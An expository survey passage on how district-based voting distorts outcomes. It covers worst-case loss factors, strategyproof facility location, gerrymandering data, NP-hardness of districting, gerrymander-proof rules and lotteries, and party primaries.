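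For the average of maxima, districts cause no loss at all. If a district's outermost voters are at $l$ and $r$, the distance from a site $z$ to the farther of them is

$$\left| z - \frac{l+r}{2} \right| + \frac{r-l}{2}.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the site, so the midpoint is the only information about the district needed in the second stage. The median of the reported midpoints is therefore the best site, and the two-stage procedure causes no loss in this case. For the two objectives that take a maximum across districts, the factor is 2.

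### Honest reports

Rules that use exact positions give voters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a single district chooses between sites at 0 and 1, and its voters live at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The total distances are 1.7 to site 0 and 1.3 to site 1, so site 1 wins. If one of the voters at 0.4 claims to live at 0, the totals swap and site 0 wins, which is closer to that voter's true position.

A procedure is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting a position. Medians have this property, because a voter on one side of the median can only move it further away by misreporting. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris let each district report the site closest to its median voter and elect the median report. With a fixed list of sites, this procedure has a factor of 7, the best that any strategyproof procedure can achieve. The factor is the same as for rankings, because if a district's report could change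 when voters moved without changing their rankings, some voter could gain by pretending to have moved. Knowing the distances therefore doesn't improve the factor when the procedure must be strategyproof.

Requiring a rule that gives voters no reason to lie about their positions raises the worst-case factor by less when the facility can go anywhere. The factor for total distance rises from 2 to 3, and for each of the mixed objectives it becomes $1+\sqrt2$. For the maximum of maxima it stays at 2.

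Two papers from 2026 extend this to several facilities on a line. Deligkas, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2026), in *Distributed Agent-Constrained Truthful Facility Location*, consider facilities that must go where some voter lives, with one proposal from each district. If people need to visit both of two facilities and care about the sum of the distances, the best strategyproof procedure has a factor of $1+\sqrt2$, and dropping strategyproofness doesn't lower it. If they care only about the distance to the farther facility, the best factor is 4.5 with strategyproofness and 4 without. With $f \ge 3$ facilities, the factor for the sum of distances is between $3 - 2/f$ and $3 + 2/f$, but the factor for the farthest facility grows with $f$, from at least $2f$ to at most $2(f+1)$.

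Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Distributed Heterogeneous Two-Facility Location Problems with Max-Variant Cost*, instead fix the list of sites and let each district propose two of them. With cost again set by the farther facility, they show that the best factor a strategyproof rule can guarantee is between 3 and 7 for average cost and exactly 3 for the maximum of maxima.

### Facilities that nobody wants nearby

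People want a waste plant or a noisy factory to be as far away as possible, so the aim is to maximise its total distance from voters. Voudouris (2024), in *Metric Distortion of Obnoxious Distributed Voting*, finds that losses can then grow with the number of districts again, even though distances still obey the triangle inequality. With $k$ districts and $m$ options, his procedures lose at most a factor of $2\min\{m,k\} - 1$ if distances are known and $4\min\{m,k\} - 1$ if only rankings are. For four districts and at least four options, these factors are 7 and 15. No procedure based on rankings can guarantee a smaller factor in general. With known distances, a procedure can do so only if it sometimes overrules a district whose voters all live in the same place.

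The worst case with known distances has four sites, each at distance 1 from the others. The residents of three districts live right next to site 4, and each of these districts reports a different one of the other three sites. Residents of the last district live about 0.5 from every site and narrowly prefer site 4, so their district reports it. The four sites tie, and if site 4 wins, the plant is built beside three quarters of the population. The total distance is then about a seventh of what it would be at any other site.

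Voters choose a nearby site for a desirable facility, so their district's report shows roughly where they are. For an unwanted facility, the report shows only where they are not, which gives the second stage little information in a space with many directions. On a line, which has only two directions, the site with the greatest total distance from voters is always the leftmost or the rightmost. The procedure can therefore discard all the others, and the factors return to 3 and 7.

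## How the grouping of voters changes the outcome

The worst-case losses in the last two models assume the worst possible division of voters into districts. We can isolate the effect of the division by keeping the voters and their preferences fixed and changing only which voters share a district.

Suppose 15 voters form five districts of three. Six voters prefer option A and nine prefer B, so B wins a direct vote.

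| Grouping | Districts A wins | Districts B wins | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three districts of AAB, two of BBB | 3 | 2 | A |
| Two districts of AAA, three of BBB | 2 | 3 | B |
| One district of AAB, four of ABB | 1 | 4 | B |

In the first grouping, six of B's supporters are in two districts, where four would have been enough to win both. The other three are spread across three districts, each of which B loses by one vote. Concentrating supporters in this way is called packing, and spreading them out is called cracking. Gerrymandering is the use of either technique to help one side.

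*Representation in District-Based Elections* reports that Republicans won 53.3 percent of the vote and 10 of the 13 seats under North Carolina's 2016 map for the US House of Representatives. In 2019, the Supreme Court ruled in a dispute over this map that federal judges cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering.

### Random groupings of real voters

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues used real preferences to measure the effect of grouping. Their data came from the Jester dataset, which contains ratings of 100 jokes by about 70,000 people on a scale from −10 to 10. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 100 people at random from those who had rated all eight of the most-rated jokes. They made the ratings non-negative, scaled each person's to sum to 1, and divided the people into districts at random. Distortion here means the actual ratio in each run, not the worst case.

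Under plurality voting, average distortion was 3.71 percent higher with 5 districts than in a direct vote, and 6.44 percent higher with 25. The direct vote's distortion was about 1.05, so even with 25 districts the elected joke had roughly nine tenths of the best joke's value.

In 2024, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris repeated the experiment with districts of equal size. The table includes two rules not described earlier. The harmonic rule gives an option 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Veto elects the option that the fewest voters rank last.

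| Districts | Range | Plurality | Borda | Harmonic | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct vote) | 1 | 1.049 | 1.007 | 1.017 | 1.035 |
| 2 | 1.017 | 1.070 | 1.018 | 1.020 | 1.059 |
| 5 | 1.018 | 1.064 | 1.020 | 1.036 | 1.070 |
| 25 | 1.022 | 1.067 | 1.031 | 1.107 | 1.142 |

Plurality's distortion now rises by only 1.4 percent with 5 districts and 1.7 percent with 25. The earlier experiment apparently let district sizes vary, which may explain part of the difference. For range voting and plurality, most of the loss appears with just two districts. Veto gets steadily worse as the number of districts grows. With 25 districts, this is because the four voters in each district can rank at most four of the eight jokes last, so at least four jokes tie.

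Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris also drew voters' values from three probability distributions, with similar results. Range voting lost between 3 and 6 percent with districts, and splitting voters further after the first split did not clearly increase the loss. They attribute this to homogeneity, since random groups from one population resemble each other.

Random grouping is also the main reason not to apply these numbers to real elections, because it removes the lasting differences between places that cause most of the problems with districts in practice. It also adds noise that real districts lack, because a group of four people can differ a lot from the population by chance, while a random group of 700,000 would hardly differ at all. In this dataset, there was also little efficiency to lose under any method of grouping, since even lotteries that choose among the eight jokes almost at random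 have a distortion of only about 1.17.

### The worst of 100 groupings

In a second design, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues drew 100 random groupings for each set of voters and kept the one with the highest distortion. With two to five districts, they reported average distortions between 4.46 and 5.49 for four voting rules.

Trying many random groupings can make an unlikely result almost certain. In the example with 15 voters, there are 5,005 ways to place A's six supporters in the 15 seats, and A wins in 270 of them, or 5.4 percent. The chance that A wins in at least one of 100 random groupings is 99.6 percent.

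But the reported averages are hard to reconcile with the other Jester results. The 100 voters divide 100 points of value among eight jokes, so an average joke is worth 12.5. If a nearly random choice has a distortion of 1.17, the best joke is worth about 15. With two districts, either equal in size or weighted by size, the winner must have carried a district with at least 50 voters. Under range voting it has at least an eighth of the value there, or 6.25 points. The average distortion therefore can't be much above 15/6.25, or 2.4, yet the reported figure for two weighted districts is 4.46. The two studies agree closely on direct votes, so a difference in the data probably doesn't explain the gap. A deliberately bad grouping surely does more harm than a random one, but these figures are not a reliable measure of how much more.

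The design also differs from real gerrymandering because it searches for the grouping that makes the population as badly off as possible, while a party that draws a map wants to win seats and has no particular interest in causing that harm.

### Drawing districts to elect the best option

If a malicious designer can use the grouping to do harm, a benevolent one might use it to remove the loss. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that with range voting this is sometimes impossible. Consider six voters who must form two districts of three:

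| Voters | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| **Total** | **1.86** | **2.28** | **1.86** |

Option b is the best option, a compromise that no voter ranks first. However the voters are split into two districts of three, at least two voters in each district share a favourite. That favourite is worth at least 1.24 in the district, while b is worth 1.14, so b loses both districts. Similar electorates exist for any larger number of districts.

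The equal-size requirement matters in this example. If five of the voters share a district, b wins that district by 1.90 to 1.86, and it also wins the election if districts are weighted in proportion to their size.

For other electorates a good grouping exists, but finding it may be impractical. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that deciding whether any equal grouping elects the best option is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP problem is NP-complete if a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve every other NP problem. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

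The proof shows that drawing districts can be as hard as the NP-complete puzzle of splitting a list of numbers into two halves with the same count and the same sum. For example, the numbers 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 each become a voter. Each voter gives that amount of value to a common option t, 0.49 to a private favourite, and the rest to a second private option. No other voter values these private options. Option t is worth 1 in total, about twice as much as any other option.

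In a district of two voters, t wins only if their numbers sum to more than 0.49. If the voters with 0.1 and 0.4 share one district and those with 0.2 and 0.3 share the other, t wins both. Under any other pairing, t wins only one district, which leaves a tie. With the numbers 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.45, no pairing lets t win both districts. A fast method for drawing the districts would therefore also solve the number puzzle. The same construction shows that when there are at least as many options as voters, even guaranteeing a loss below a factor of 2 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

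When voters outnumber options, as they usually do, the proof covers only five or more districts, and the question is open for two, three or four. The hard versions of the number puzzle also involve numbers with many digits, so the result doesn't rule out a fast method when voters report their values to one or two decimal places.

### Dealing out the voters

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that, with plurality voting, a designer can always divide voters into equal groups that reproduce the result of a direct vote, and that a computer can find such a grouping quickly.

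One way to group voters so that the direct winner also wins by districts is to line them up by favourite, with the direct winner's supporters first, and assign them to districts in rotation. This spreads each option's supporters as evenly as whole numbers allow. Suppose ties go to the direct winner, which has $f+1$ supporters in $r$ districts and $f$ in each of the others. No rival has more supporters overall, so a rival can have at most $f+1$ in any district, and can have that many in at most $r$ districts. A rival can carry a district only if it has $f+1$ supporters there and the direct winner has $f$. The direct winner therefore carries at least $r$ districts and no rival carries more than $r$, so the direct winner wins the election.

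For the 15 voters, this method gives the third grouping in the table, in which B wins by four districts to one.

The designer has to know everyone's favourite in advance, and the method can't correct a bad result from a direct vote. In the earlier election where ten voters each had a different favourite, the best option could be worth 51 times as much to the voters in total as the plurality winner, and no grouping removes that risk.

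### The misrepresentation ratio

Matching the direct vote is a different aim from maximizing welfare. *Misrepresentation in District Voting*, by Bachrach, Lev and colleagues, measures the mismatch by the misrepresentation ratio, which is the score of the option that would win a direct vote divided by the score of the option that wins the most districts. Under plurality, an option's score is its number of votes.

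In their example, party A wins four of seven equal districts with 60 percent of the vote and gets no votes in the other three. A has 2.4 districts' worth of votes and B has 4.6, so the ratio of B's votes to A's is 1.92. The ratio of social welfare would be the same if every voter valued their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. The measure therefore leaves out second choices and how strongly voters hold their preferences. When the districts elect the same option as the direct vote, the ratio is 1, however poor that option is.

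Bachrach and colleagues show that under plurality with equal-sized districts, the worst ratio of a rival's votes to the winner's grows with the square of the number of options $m$. The winner may win only slightly more than $1/m$ of the districts, each with slightly more than $1/m$ of the vote, and so have about $1/m^2$ of all votes. A rival can get about half of all votes by winning almost as many districts unanimously and coming a close second in the rest. With many large districts, the ratio approaches $1 + m^2/2$, or 51 for ten options. If the winner must win more than half the districts, as a party must to govern alone, the ratio approaches only $m+1$, or 11 for ten options. If districts differ in size but count equally, the ratio has no upper limit.

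The ratios in real inversions are far below these numbers. In the British inversion of 1951, the ratio was 1.02. Bachrach and colleagues use a Conservative share of 44.3 percent, which would raise the ratio to 1.10 because it leaves out the allied National Liberals.

They also simulated elections with 15 districts and three to seven candidates. When every voter ranked the candidates at random and the districts used the Borda count, the average ratio stayed below 1.01 and fell as the districts grew. In another version, each district had its own typical ranking, which its voters followed with errors. Under plurality, the average ratio in this version stayed below 1.14, but it was higher with more candidates and remained above 1 even in large districts. The earlier results on inversions follow the same pattern.

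### Local majorities against the statewide vote

The drawback of spreading voters evenly across districts is that a party with 51 percent of the vote wins every seat in parliament, because each district has the same party split as the country. *Representation in District-Based Elections* instead takes the map as given and examines how to assign the seats when there are two parties.

The model counts two kinds of misrepresentation. The local kind is the number of voters whose district seat goes to the party they oppose, measured in units of one district's population. The statewide kind is the gap between a party's seats and its proportional share. A rule minimizes

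$$(1-w) \times \text{local} + w \times \text{statewide},$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At $w=0$, each district's majority gets its seat. As $w$ rises, the underrepresented party also receives districts that it lost, starting with its narrowest defeats.

In the first grouping of the 15 voters, A has three seats, but its proportional share with six votes is only two. Suppose the rule gives one of A's districts to B. Two local voters lose the representative they wanted and one gains, so local misrepresentation rises by a third of a district, while statewide misrepresentation falls by one seat. The change is worthwhile if $w \ge (1-w)/3$, or $w \ge 1/4$. In the third grouping, A has one seat too few, and by the same calculation it gets a second seat at the same weight. If $w$ is above 1/4, A therefore gets two seats under all three groupings, and the designer gains nothing by choosing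 among them. Only $w=1$ guarantees this for every electorate, but some districts then get a representative whom most of their voters rejected.

The ordinary result holds until the weight given to the statewide vote is large enough for a first seat to change hands. For the 2024 House elections, that weight was 0.1246 in Texas, where Republicans were overrepresented, and 0.0009 in California, where Democrats were. California's figure means little by itself because it reflects a single seat that Democrats won by about a tenth of a percentage point. A more informative comparison is that, as the weight increases, ten Californian seats would change hands before the first Texan one. Both states have since adopted new maps.

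Across House elections from 2002 to 2024 in states with at least eight districts, the authority that drew the map made a large difference.

| Who drew the map | Elections | Seat share minus vote share, in points | Efficiency gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic legislature | 49 | 14.4 for Democrats | 4.8 for Democrats |
| Republican legislature | 91 | 14.3 for Republicans | 10.6 for Republicans |
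| Split control or nonpartisan body | 69 | 3.3 for Democrats | 1.0 for Republicans |
| Court | 40 | 2.3 for Republicans | 4.6 for Republicans |

The efficiency gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, as a share of all votes. A vote is wasted if it goes to a losing candidate, or to a winner beyond the half needed to win. The measure treats a seat bonus for the larger party as neutral, so the gap is zero when a party wins every seat with 75 percent of the vote in each district.

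The two legislatures look equally partisan by the first measure and very different by the second. The gap between the measures is the party's vote share minus 50 percent, so the averages imply that Democrats won about 60 percent of the vote in elections on maps they drew, and Republicans about 54 percent on theirs. Both parties drew maps in states where they were already ahead, and single-member seats usually favour the larger party even without manipulation, so the 14-point advantages do not measure gerrymandering alone.

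### What geography allows

All the results above, except those for actual House elections, assume that a designer could assign any voter to any district. Real districts usually have to be contiguous, and neighbours tend to vote alike, so a designer can neither spread like-minded voters evenly across districts nor draw the most extreme gerrymanders.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues cite a study by Lewenberg, Lev and Rosenschein in which the designer places ballot boxes on a map and each voter uses the nearest one. This geographic constraint makes it NP-hard for a benevolent designer to make the direct plurality winner win the districts, a task that is otherwise easy.

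Parties can gerrymander despite this hardness because they need only a very good map, not the best one. In *Combatting Gerrymandering with Ranked Choice Voting*, Garg, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built House maps from census tracts, with contiguous districts whose populations were within 1 percent of equal. Their program splits a state into regions, and those into smaller ones, in many random ways. The most partisan map of a region combines the most partisan maps of its parts, so the program can search about a trillion maps in the largest states without listing them. They predict seats from past statewide elections, so the results are sensitive to which elections they use. With single-member districts, the difference in seats between the best map for Republicans and the best for Democrats varies greatly from state to state. They also cite research by Borodin and others, which found that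 requiring compact districts is ineffective against gerrymandering.

A map drawn without partisan information can still favour one party because of where voters live. Massachusetts is the standard example. Republicans make up 40 percent of the state's voters, by Garg and colleagues' estimate, but are spread so evenly that no map of single-member districts gives them a proportional share of the seats. Duchin and colleagues, using presidential and Senate elections from 2000 to 2010, found no possible district with a Republican majority. Garg and colleagues also counted elections for governor, where Republicans do better, and could draw such a district.

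## Ways to keep the information that districts discard

District boundaries can change the outcome only because the second stage receives less information than a direct vote would use. The amount of information needed for every map to produce the same winner depends on the voting rule and on whether the second stage may use randomness or consult the voters again.

### Passing on totals

The simplest remedy is for each district to report its whole count. Plurality, Borda and range voting are all scoring rules, in which each ballot gives points to the options and the option with the most points wins. An option's national score is the sum of its district scores, so adding up the district counts always gives the same result as a direct vote. In the example of 15 voters in five districts, B has nine votes and A has six under all three groupings. Similarly, if every district reports its voters'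 total distance to each site, the second stage can always find the best site.

These reports are short. A scoring rule needs one number per option, however many voters the district has. Copeland's rule, which compares options in pairs, needs one count per pair, or 45 counts for ten options. Elimination rules, such as the single transferable vote (STV), need more information. Under STV, the option with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choices. First-place totals don't show where those votes will go, so the districts must either recount after each national elimination or report how many voters cast each possible ranking. Ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings.

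The reports also have to be raw totals. If districts report percentages and the second stage averages them equally, voters in small districts count for more. (Splitting a state's electors in proportion to its vote is a rounded version of the same idea.)

If districts report their full vote totals, however, they no longer decide anything. They only count votes for a direct vote, which is roughly how the interstate compact would use the states. It is harder to let each district make its own decision and still get the same result as a direct vote.

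### Passing on only a name

Chambers (2008), in *Consistent representative democracy*, studied rules that achieve this when each voter names one option. Let $f$ be a voting rule that works for any number of voters, and let $x$ be the list of votes. Divide the voters into districts $N_1, \dots, N_K$, apply $f$ in each, and replace every vote with the name of that voter's district winner. Then apply $f$ again to the new votes. The rule is representative consistent if the result is always the same as in a direct vote:

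$$f(x) = f\big(f(x_{N_1})^{N_1}, \dots, f(x_{N_K})^{N_K}\big).$$

Here $x_{N_1}$ is the list of votes in the first district, and the superscript means that everyone in the district counts as a supporter of its winner. District weights therefore match district sizes. Plurality fails the test because A can win the 15-voter election by districts but lose it in a direct vote.

Chambers adds two modest conditions. Unanimity means an option wins if everyone votes for it, and anonymity means it doesn't matter who cast which vote. He proves that when the number of options is finite, only one family of rules, which he calls partial priority rules, meets all three conditions. Such a rule uses a fixed table, known in mathematics as a meet-semilattice, to combine any two options into one. An option combined with itself stays the same, and the order and grouping of the options don't affect the result.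 The winner is the combination of all the options that received votes, so a thousand votes for an option have the same effect as one.

The proof is short when there are only two options, a and b. Suppose that one vote for a and one vote for b together elect a. Take any electorate with at least one a supporter, pair that voter with a b supporter in one district, and give every other voter a district of their own. The mixed district elects a, so its b supporter now counts as an a supporter, and representative consistency guarantees that the national result hasn't changed. Repeat this until no votes for b remain. Unanimity then elects a, so a single vote for a beats any number of votes for b.

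With more options, the winner can be something nobody voted for. Suppose a town can build a school, a road, both or neither, and builds only the projects that every ballot includes. How the districts are drawn doesn't change the result, because a project is on every district's list exactly when it is on every ballot. But if 999 people vote for the school alone and one votes for the road alone, the town builds neither.

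Some institutions give each member a veto, including the Council of the European Union when it decides foreign policy. The Council's decisions still depend on where national borders lie, unless each country also requires unanimity among its own citizens.

Chambers requires both stages to use the same rule, and the rule to work for an electorate of any size. These conditions may seem too strict, and Bervoets and Merlin (2010) drop both in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*. They fix the number of voters and districts, let each district use its own rule, and give the second stage only the winners' names, not the districts' sizes. They require only that moving voters between districts never changes the outcome, not that the outcome matches a direct vote. Their one condition on the districts is that a candidate who gets all of a district's votes wins it.

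The result is hardly better. Either the same candidate always wins, or any single voter could overturn some candidate's unanimous victory by voting differently. With two candidates, the only non-constant procedures are four unanimity rules. Two are Chambers's rules. The other two are perverse, because one candidate wins only if everyone votes for the opponent.

Bervoets and Merlin then relax the condition on districts so that it applies only to districts with a single voter. This also allows some strange parity rules. In one of them, a wins a district by getting an odd number of votes there, and wins the election by carrying an odd number of districts. District boundaries don't affect the result, because a carries an odd number of districts exactly when a's national total is odd, but this also means that a would win with 51 votes and lose with 52.

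A weakness of these proofs is that they allow districts of any size, including one voter. For equal districts, Bervoets and Merlin can extend the two-candidate result only to districts of two voters, although they expect the pattern to hold more widely. Fixed sizes matter in practice because voters can exploit districts without moving, by swapping votes with people in other districts, which leaves every district's size unchanged. Supporters of Ralph Nader proposed such swaps between states during the 2000 US election, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that the Constitution protects them. In *On Avoiding Vote Swapping*, Bervoets and Merlin look for rules that need only resist such swaps, and again reach a negative result.

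### Passing on a ranking or a share

A district could report more than its winner without reporting its whole count. In *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, Mori (2026) lets voters submit full rankings, with ties allowed, and lets each district pass on a collective ranking that counts once for each of its voters. He requires the rule to satisfy representative consistency and anonymity, to treat all options alike, and to rank x strictly above y whenever every voter does. No rule meets all four conditions when there are four or more options. With two options one rule does, but it declares a tie unless everyone agrees.

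Under the Borda count, districts can change the result because a district's collective ranking can hide some voters' indifference. Suppose there are three voters. The first ranks x above all other options, which tie. The second is indifferent between all options. The third ranks y above all others, which tie. In a direct vote, x and y tie for first place. If the first two voters form a district, its collective ranking is the same as the first voter's, and that ranking now counts twice, so x wins.

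Asking voters for values instead of rankings doesn't help if each district's totals are then rescaled to a standard range. Mori considers relative utilitarianism, which rescales each voter's values so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them up. It fails for the same reason, because rescaling the district's totals turns one voter's preference into two. He proves a matching impossibility result for cardinal preferences with three or more options. Unscaled totals avoid the problem because they keep the size of x's lead.

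Another way is to allow more outcomes. Chambers (2005), in *An axiomatic theory of political representation*, shows that under his three conditions, a rule can treat any two options in only two ways. Either the result is the same whenever both get at least one vote, or every split of the votes gives a different result. There are infinitely many splits, so the second kind of rule needs infinitely many outcomes. An outcome could be an assembly with 57 percent of its members in favour, or a lottery with a 57 percent chance of adoption.

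Such rules can come surprisingly close to winner-take-all districts. For example, suppose a district where a share $p$ of voters supports A reports the number

$$r = \frac{p^{10}}{p^{10} + (1-p)^{10}}.$$

A district with 60 percent support for A reports 0.983, nearly a full win for A, while one with 51 percent support reports 0.599. The second stage converts the reports back into shares, averages them by population and applies the formula again, and the result doesn't depend on how the district lines are drawn. Chambers proves that rules of this kind can approximate majority rule in single-member districts as closely as one likes, and he considers this perhaps his most important result. However, the exact vote share can be recovered from the decimals of the report, so the district is still passing on its count in encoded form. With more than two options, essentially only the plain proportional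 average works.

### Drawing lots

If the outcome is a lottery, the districts can draw separately under the plain average, and the second stage then needs only a name from each district. This doesn't work under the steep formula, because one drawn name doesn't reveal the share behind it.

Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris prove this for point-voting schemes. A point-voting scheme picks a voter at random and elects that voter's $t$-th favourite option with probability $p_t$, where $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_m \ge 0$ and the probabilities sum to 1. If $p_1 = 1$, the scheme always elects that voter's favourite and is called a random ballot. Making the probabilities proportional to Borda points gives a Borda lottery, and other scoring rules can be turned into lotteries the same way.

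To use the scheme with districts, each district $d$ applies it to its own $n_d$ voters and reports the name drawn. The second stage then draws one district, with probability $n_d/n$, and elects its winner. If voter $i$ ranks option $a$ in position $\sigma_i(a)$, the probability that $a$ wins is

$$\sum_d \frac{n_d}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{n_d} \sum_{i \in d} p_{\sigma_i(a)} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i p_{\sigma_i(a)}.$$

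The district sizes cancel, and the right-hand side is the probability in a direct draw. This holds for every map and for districts of any size.

In the earlier seven-voter example, a direct random ballot elects b with probability 3/7 and a and c with probability 2/7 each. With districts, b can win through the first district, with probability 3/7 × 1/3, or through the third, with probability 2/7, again a total of 3/7. Expected social welfare is 2.24 with or without districts, and the best option's welfare is 1.7 times that. Ordinary district voting elected c, with a loss of 2.8.

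Point-voting also gives voters no reason to lie. A ballot matters only if its voter is drawn, and ranking an option higher never reduces its chances of being chosen.

### How much lotteries guarantee

On the sum-to-one scale, no lottery based on rankings can keep the worst-case loss below the order of $\sqrt m$. Suppose there are 100 options, and voters form ten equal groups with different favourites. The lottery must give at least one of these favourites a chance of 10 percent or less. If that group cares only about its favourite and everyone else is indifferent, the favourite has a total value of $0.109n$ and every other option $0.009n$. The favourite's value is then at least 5.7 times the lottery's expected value.

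A lottery designed by Boutilier and colleagues nearly reaches this limit. Half the time it picks an option completely at random, and otherwise it uses point-voting with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Let $H_m$ be the sum of these numbers up to $1/m$, and let $s$ be the average number of points that voters give the best option. Two limits on the loss follow:

- The lottery elects the best option with probability at least $s/2H_m$, so the loss is at most $2H_m/s$.
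- Since a voter's values sum to 1, the option in position $t$ is worth at most $1/t$ to that voter, and the best option is worth at most $sn$ in total. The completely random half of the lottery contributes an expected welfare of $n/2m$, so the loss is also at most $2ms$.

As $s$ rises, the first limit falls and the second rises. They meet at $2\sqrt{mH_m}$, which is of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$ because $H_m$ grows like the logarithm of $m$. With ten options, the loss is guaranteed to be at most a factor of 10.8, whatever the number of districts, while plurality in four equal districts can lose a factor of 301.

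This requires both stages to be random. If districts elect their winners by range voting and only the second stage is random, the worst-case loss with $k$ equal districts is of order $k$, because each winner is worth at least as much to its own district as the best option overall, and each district has a $1/k$ chance of being drawn. But if districts choose their winners deterministically from rankings, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris show that the loss is still of order $km^2$, at least when ties are broken in a fixed order. Every district may then elect an option that few of its voters support, so drawing one of the winners at random hardly helps.

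When voters and options are points in a space, randomness in the second stage alone helps more. Abam and colleagues let each equal district use Plurality Matching, which loses at most a factor of 3, and then draw a district at random. Let $c_d$ be the average distance from district $d$'s voters to the best option. The district's winner costs its own voters at most $3c_d$. By way of those voters, the winner is also at most $4c_d$ from the best option, so it costs another district $g$ at most $c_g + 4c_d$. A drawn district's winner affects its own district in one case out of $k$ and other districts in the rest, which gives an average factor of

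$$\frac{3}{k} + 5\Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big) = 5 - \frac{2}{k}.$$

No procedure that randomizes only in the second stage can guarantee a lower factor. If the districts also use a random ballot, the factor falls to $3 - 2/n$, which is also the best possible with equal districts.

In the example with eight voters and two sites, a quarter of the voters only just prefer the worse site. If the rule uses no randomness, that site could win the tie between the districts, and its cost is 7 times that of the better site. Picking one of the two districts at random elects each site half the time, so the expected factor is 4. A random ballot in both stages elects the worse site a quarter of the time, so the expected factor falls to 2.5.

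The table gives the worst-case factors for procedures that use only rankings, under the four ways of measuring cost.

| Objective | No chance | Random second stage | Both stages random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of averages | 7 to 11 | $5 - 2/k$ | about 3 |
| Average of maxima | 4.24 to 7 | 3 | about 3 |
| Maximum of averages | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Maximum of maxima | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Even with lotteries, districts do slightly worse than a direct vote in this model. Their factor for average cost is about 3, compared with 2.753 for the best lottery known for a direct vote. But the proof that districts can't do better uses districts of one voter each, so larger districts might allow some improvement.

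### What lotteries do in practice

These guarantees are a poor guide to how the lotteries perform in ordinary electorates. In Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris's experiment with joke ratings, adding districts barely changed the lotteries' results, as the theorem predicts. But their average loss was higher than plurality's, at a factor of about 1.13 for the random ballot, 1.15 for the Borda lottery and 1.16 to 1.17 for the lottery with the best worst-case guarantee. Plurality never exceeded 1.07. Among the simple deterministic rules, only veto with 25 districts did worse than the random ballot.

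When most voters broadly agree, a rule that sometimes elects an unpopular option lowers welfare for little benefit. Because the districts were random, the experiment also doesn't test lotteries in a country with lasting regional differences, where they should help most.

Voters may also reject chance on principle. Under a random ballot, a candidate with 2 percent support becomes president in one election out of 50, and a good average over many elections won't console the people who live under that president. The lottery with the best guarantee is even harder to defend, because when everyone ranks the same one of ten options first, it elects that option only 22 percent of the time.

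Chance is easier to accept when it averages out over many draws, as it would in a parliamentary election but not in a single national decision. If each of the 650 British constituencies had chosen its MP in 2024 by drawing one ballot at random, Labour could have expected about 219 seats, give or take about 12, for its 33.7 percent of the vote (assuming equal turnout), and Parliament would have been nearly proportional.

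### Letting everyone choose among the group winners

Having the voters vote again in the second stage can also recover lost information. In party primaries, each party's supporters choose a candidate, and then the whole electorate chooses between the nominees. *Primarily about primaries* (Borodin, Lev and colleagues, 2024) compares this system with a direct vote, counting a winner as worse the farther they are from the voters.

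Party primaries differ from district voting in two ways. Each party chooses among its own candidates, while districts all choose from the same list. Every voter also casts a ballot in the final, which in district voting is decided using only the name each district chose and that district's weight.

Borodin and colleagues give an example with 100 voters on a line. The left party has 24 voters at 0 and 26 just left of 0.5, and the right party has 23 just right of 0.5 and 27 at 1. The left's candidates are a at 0.1 and b at 0.4, and the right's are c at 0.6 and d at 0.9. A direct plurality vote elects d with 27 votes because voters near the centre split between b and c. The cost of electing d is 1.46 times the lowest possible. With primaries, b beats a by 26 to 24 and d beats c by 27 to 23. Then b wins the final by 73 to 27, at a cost only 2 percent above the minimum.

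If the same two groups were districts, they would also report b and d. The second stage would end in a tie, with one district for each. The final vote breaks the tie in favour of b because nearly half of d's own group prefers b.

The main theorem limits how much worse than a direct vote primaries can be. If a voting rule has distortion $\phi$ in a direct vote, and each party has at least a share $\alpha$ of the voters, then the primary system has a distortion of at most

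$$\frac{3(1 - \alpha + \phi)}{\alpha}.$$

To see why, let $o$ be the best candidate and $w$ the winner of the primary in $o$'s party. The total distance from the party's voters to $w$ is at most $\phi$ times their total distance to $o$. For any other voter, $w$ is farther away than $o$ by at most the distance between $w$ and $o$. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at most $1+\phi$ times the average distance from the party's voters to $o$. The party has at least $\alpha n$ voters, so the extra distance for the other voters is at most $(1-\alpha)(1+\phi)/\alpha$ times the total distance from all voters to $o$. Adding $\phi$ for the party's own voters gives a factor of $(1-\alpha+\phi)/\alpha$. The majority vote in the final can increase the total distance by another factor of up to 3, as any majority vote between two options can.

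With two equal parties and the best deterministic rule, for which $\phi = 3$, the limit is 21. If the smaller party has 10 percent of voters, the limit is 117. Without a minimum party size, there is no limit. Suppose one voter lives at 0 and belongs to a party with candidates at 0 and close to 1, while 99 voters live at 1 and their party's only candidate is just beyond 2. The single voter nominates the candidate at 0, who wins the final because the other 99 voters slightly prefer 0 to their own nominee. The voters' total distance from the winner is about 99 times their total distance from the candidate close to 1.

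Primaries can't improve on the direct worst case if the parties' supporters may live anywhere. Borodin and colleagues take the worst election for a direct vote and make it one party's primary. They add a second party whose voters all live where the best candidate stands. That party's only candidate stands in the same place as the first party's winner. This raises the loss from $\phi$ to at least $2\phi - 1$, which is 5 when $\phi = 3$.

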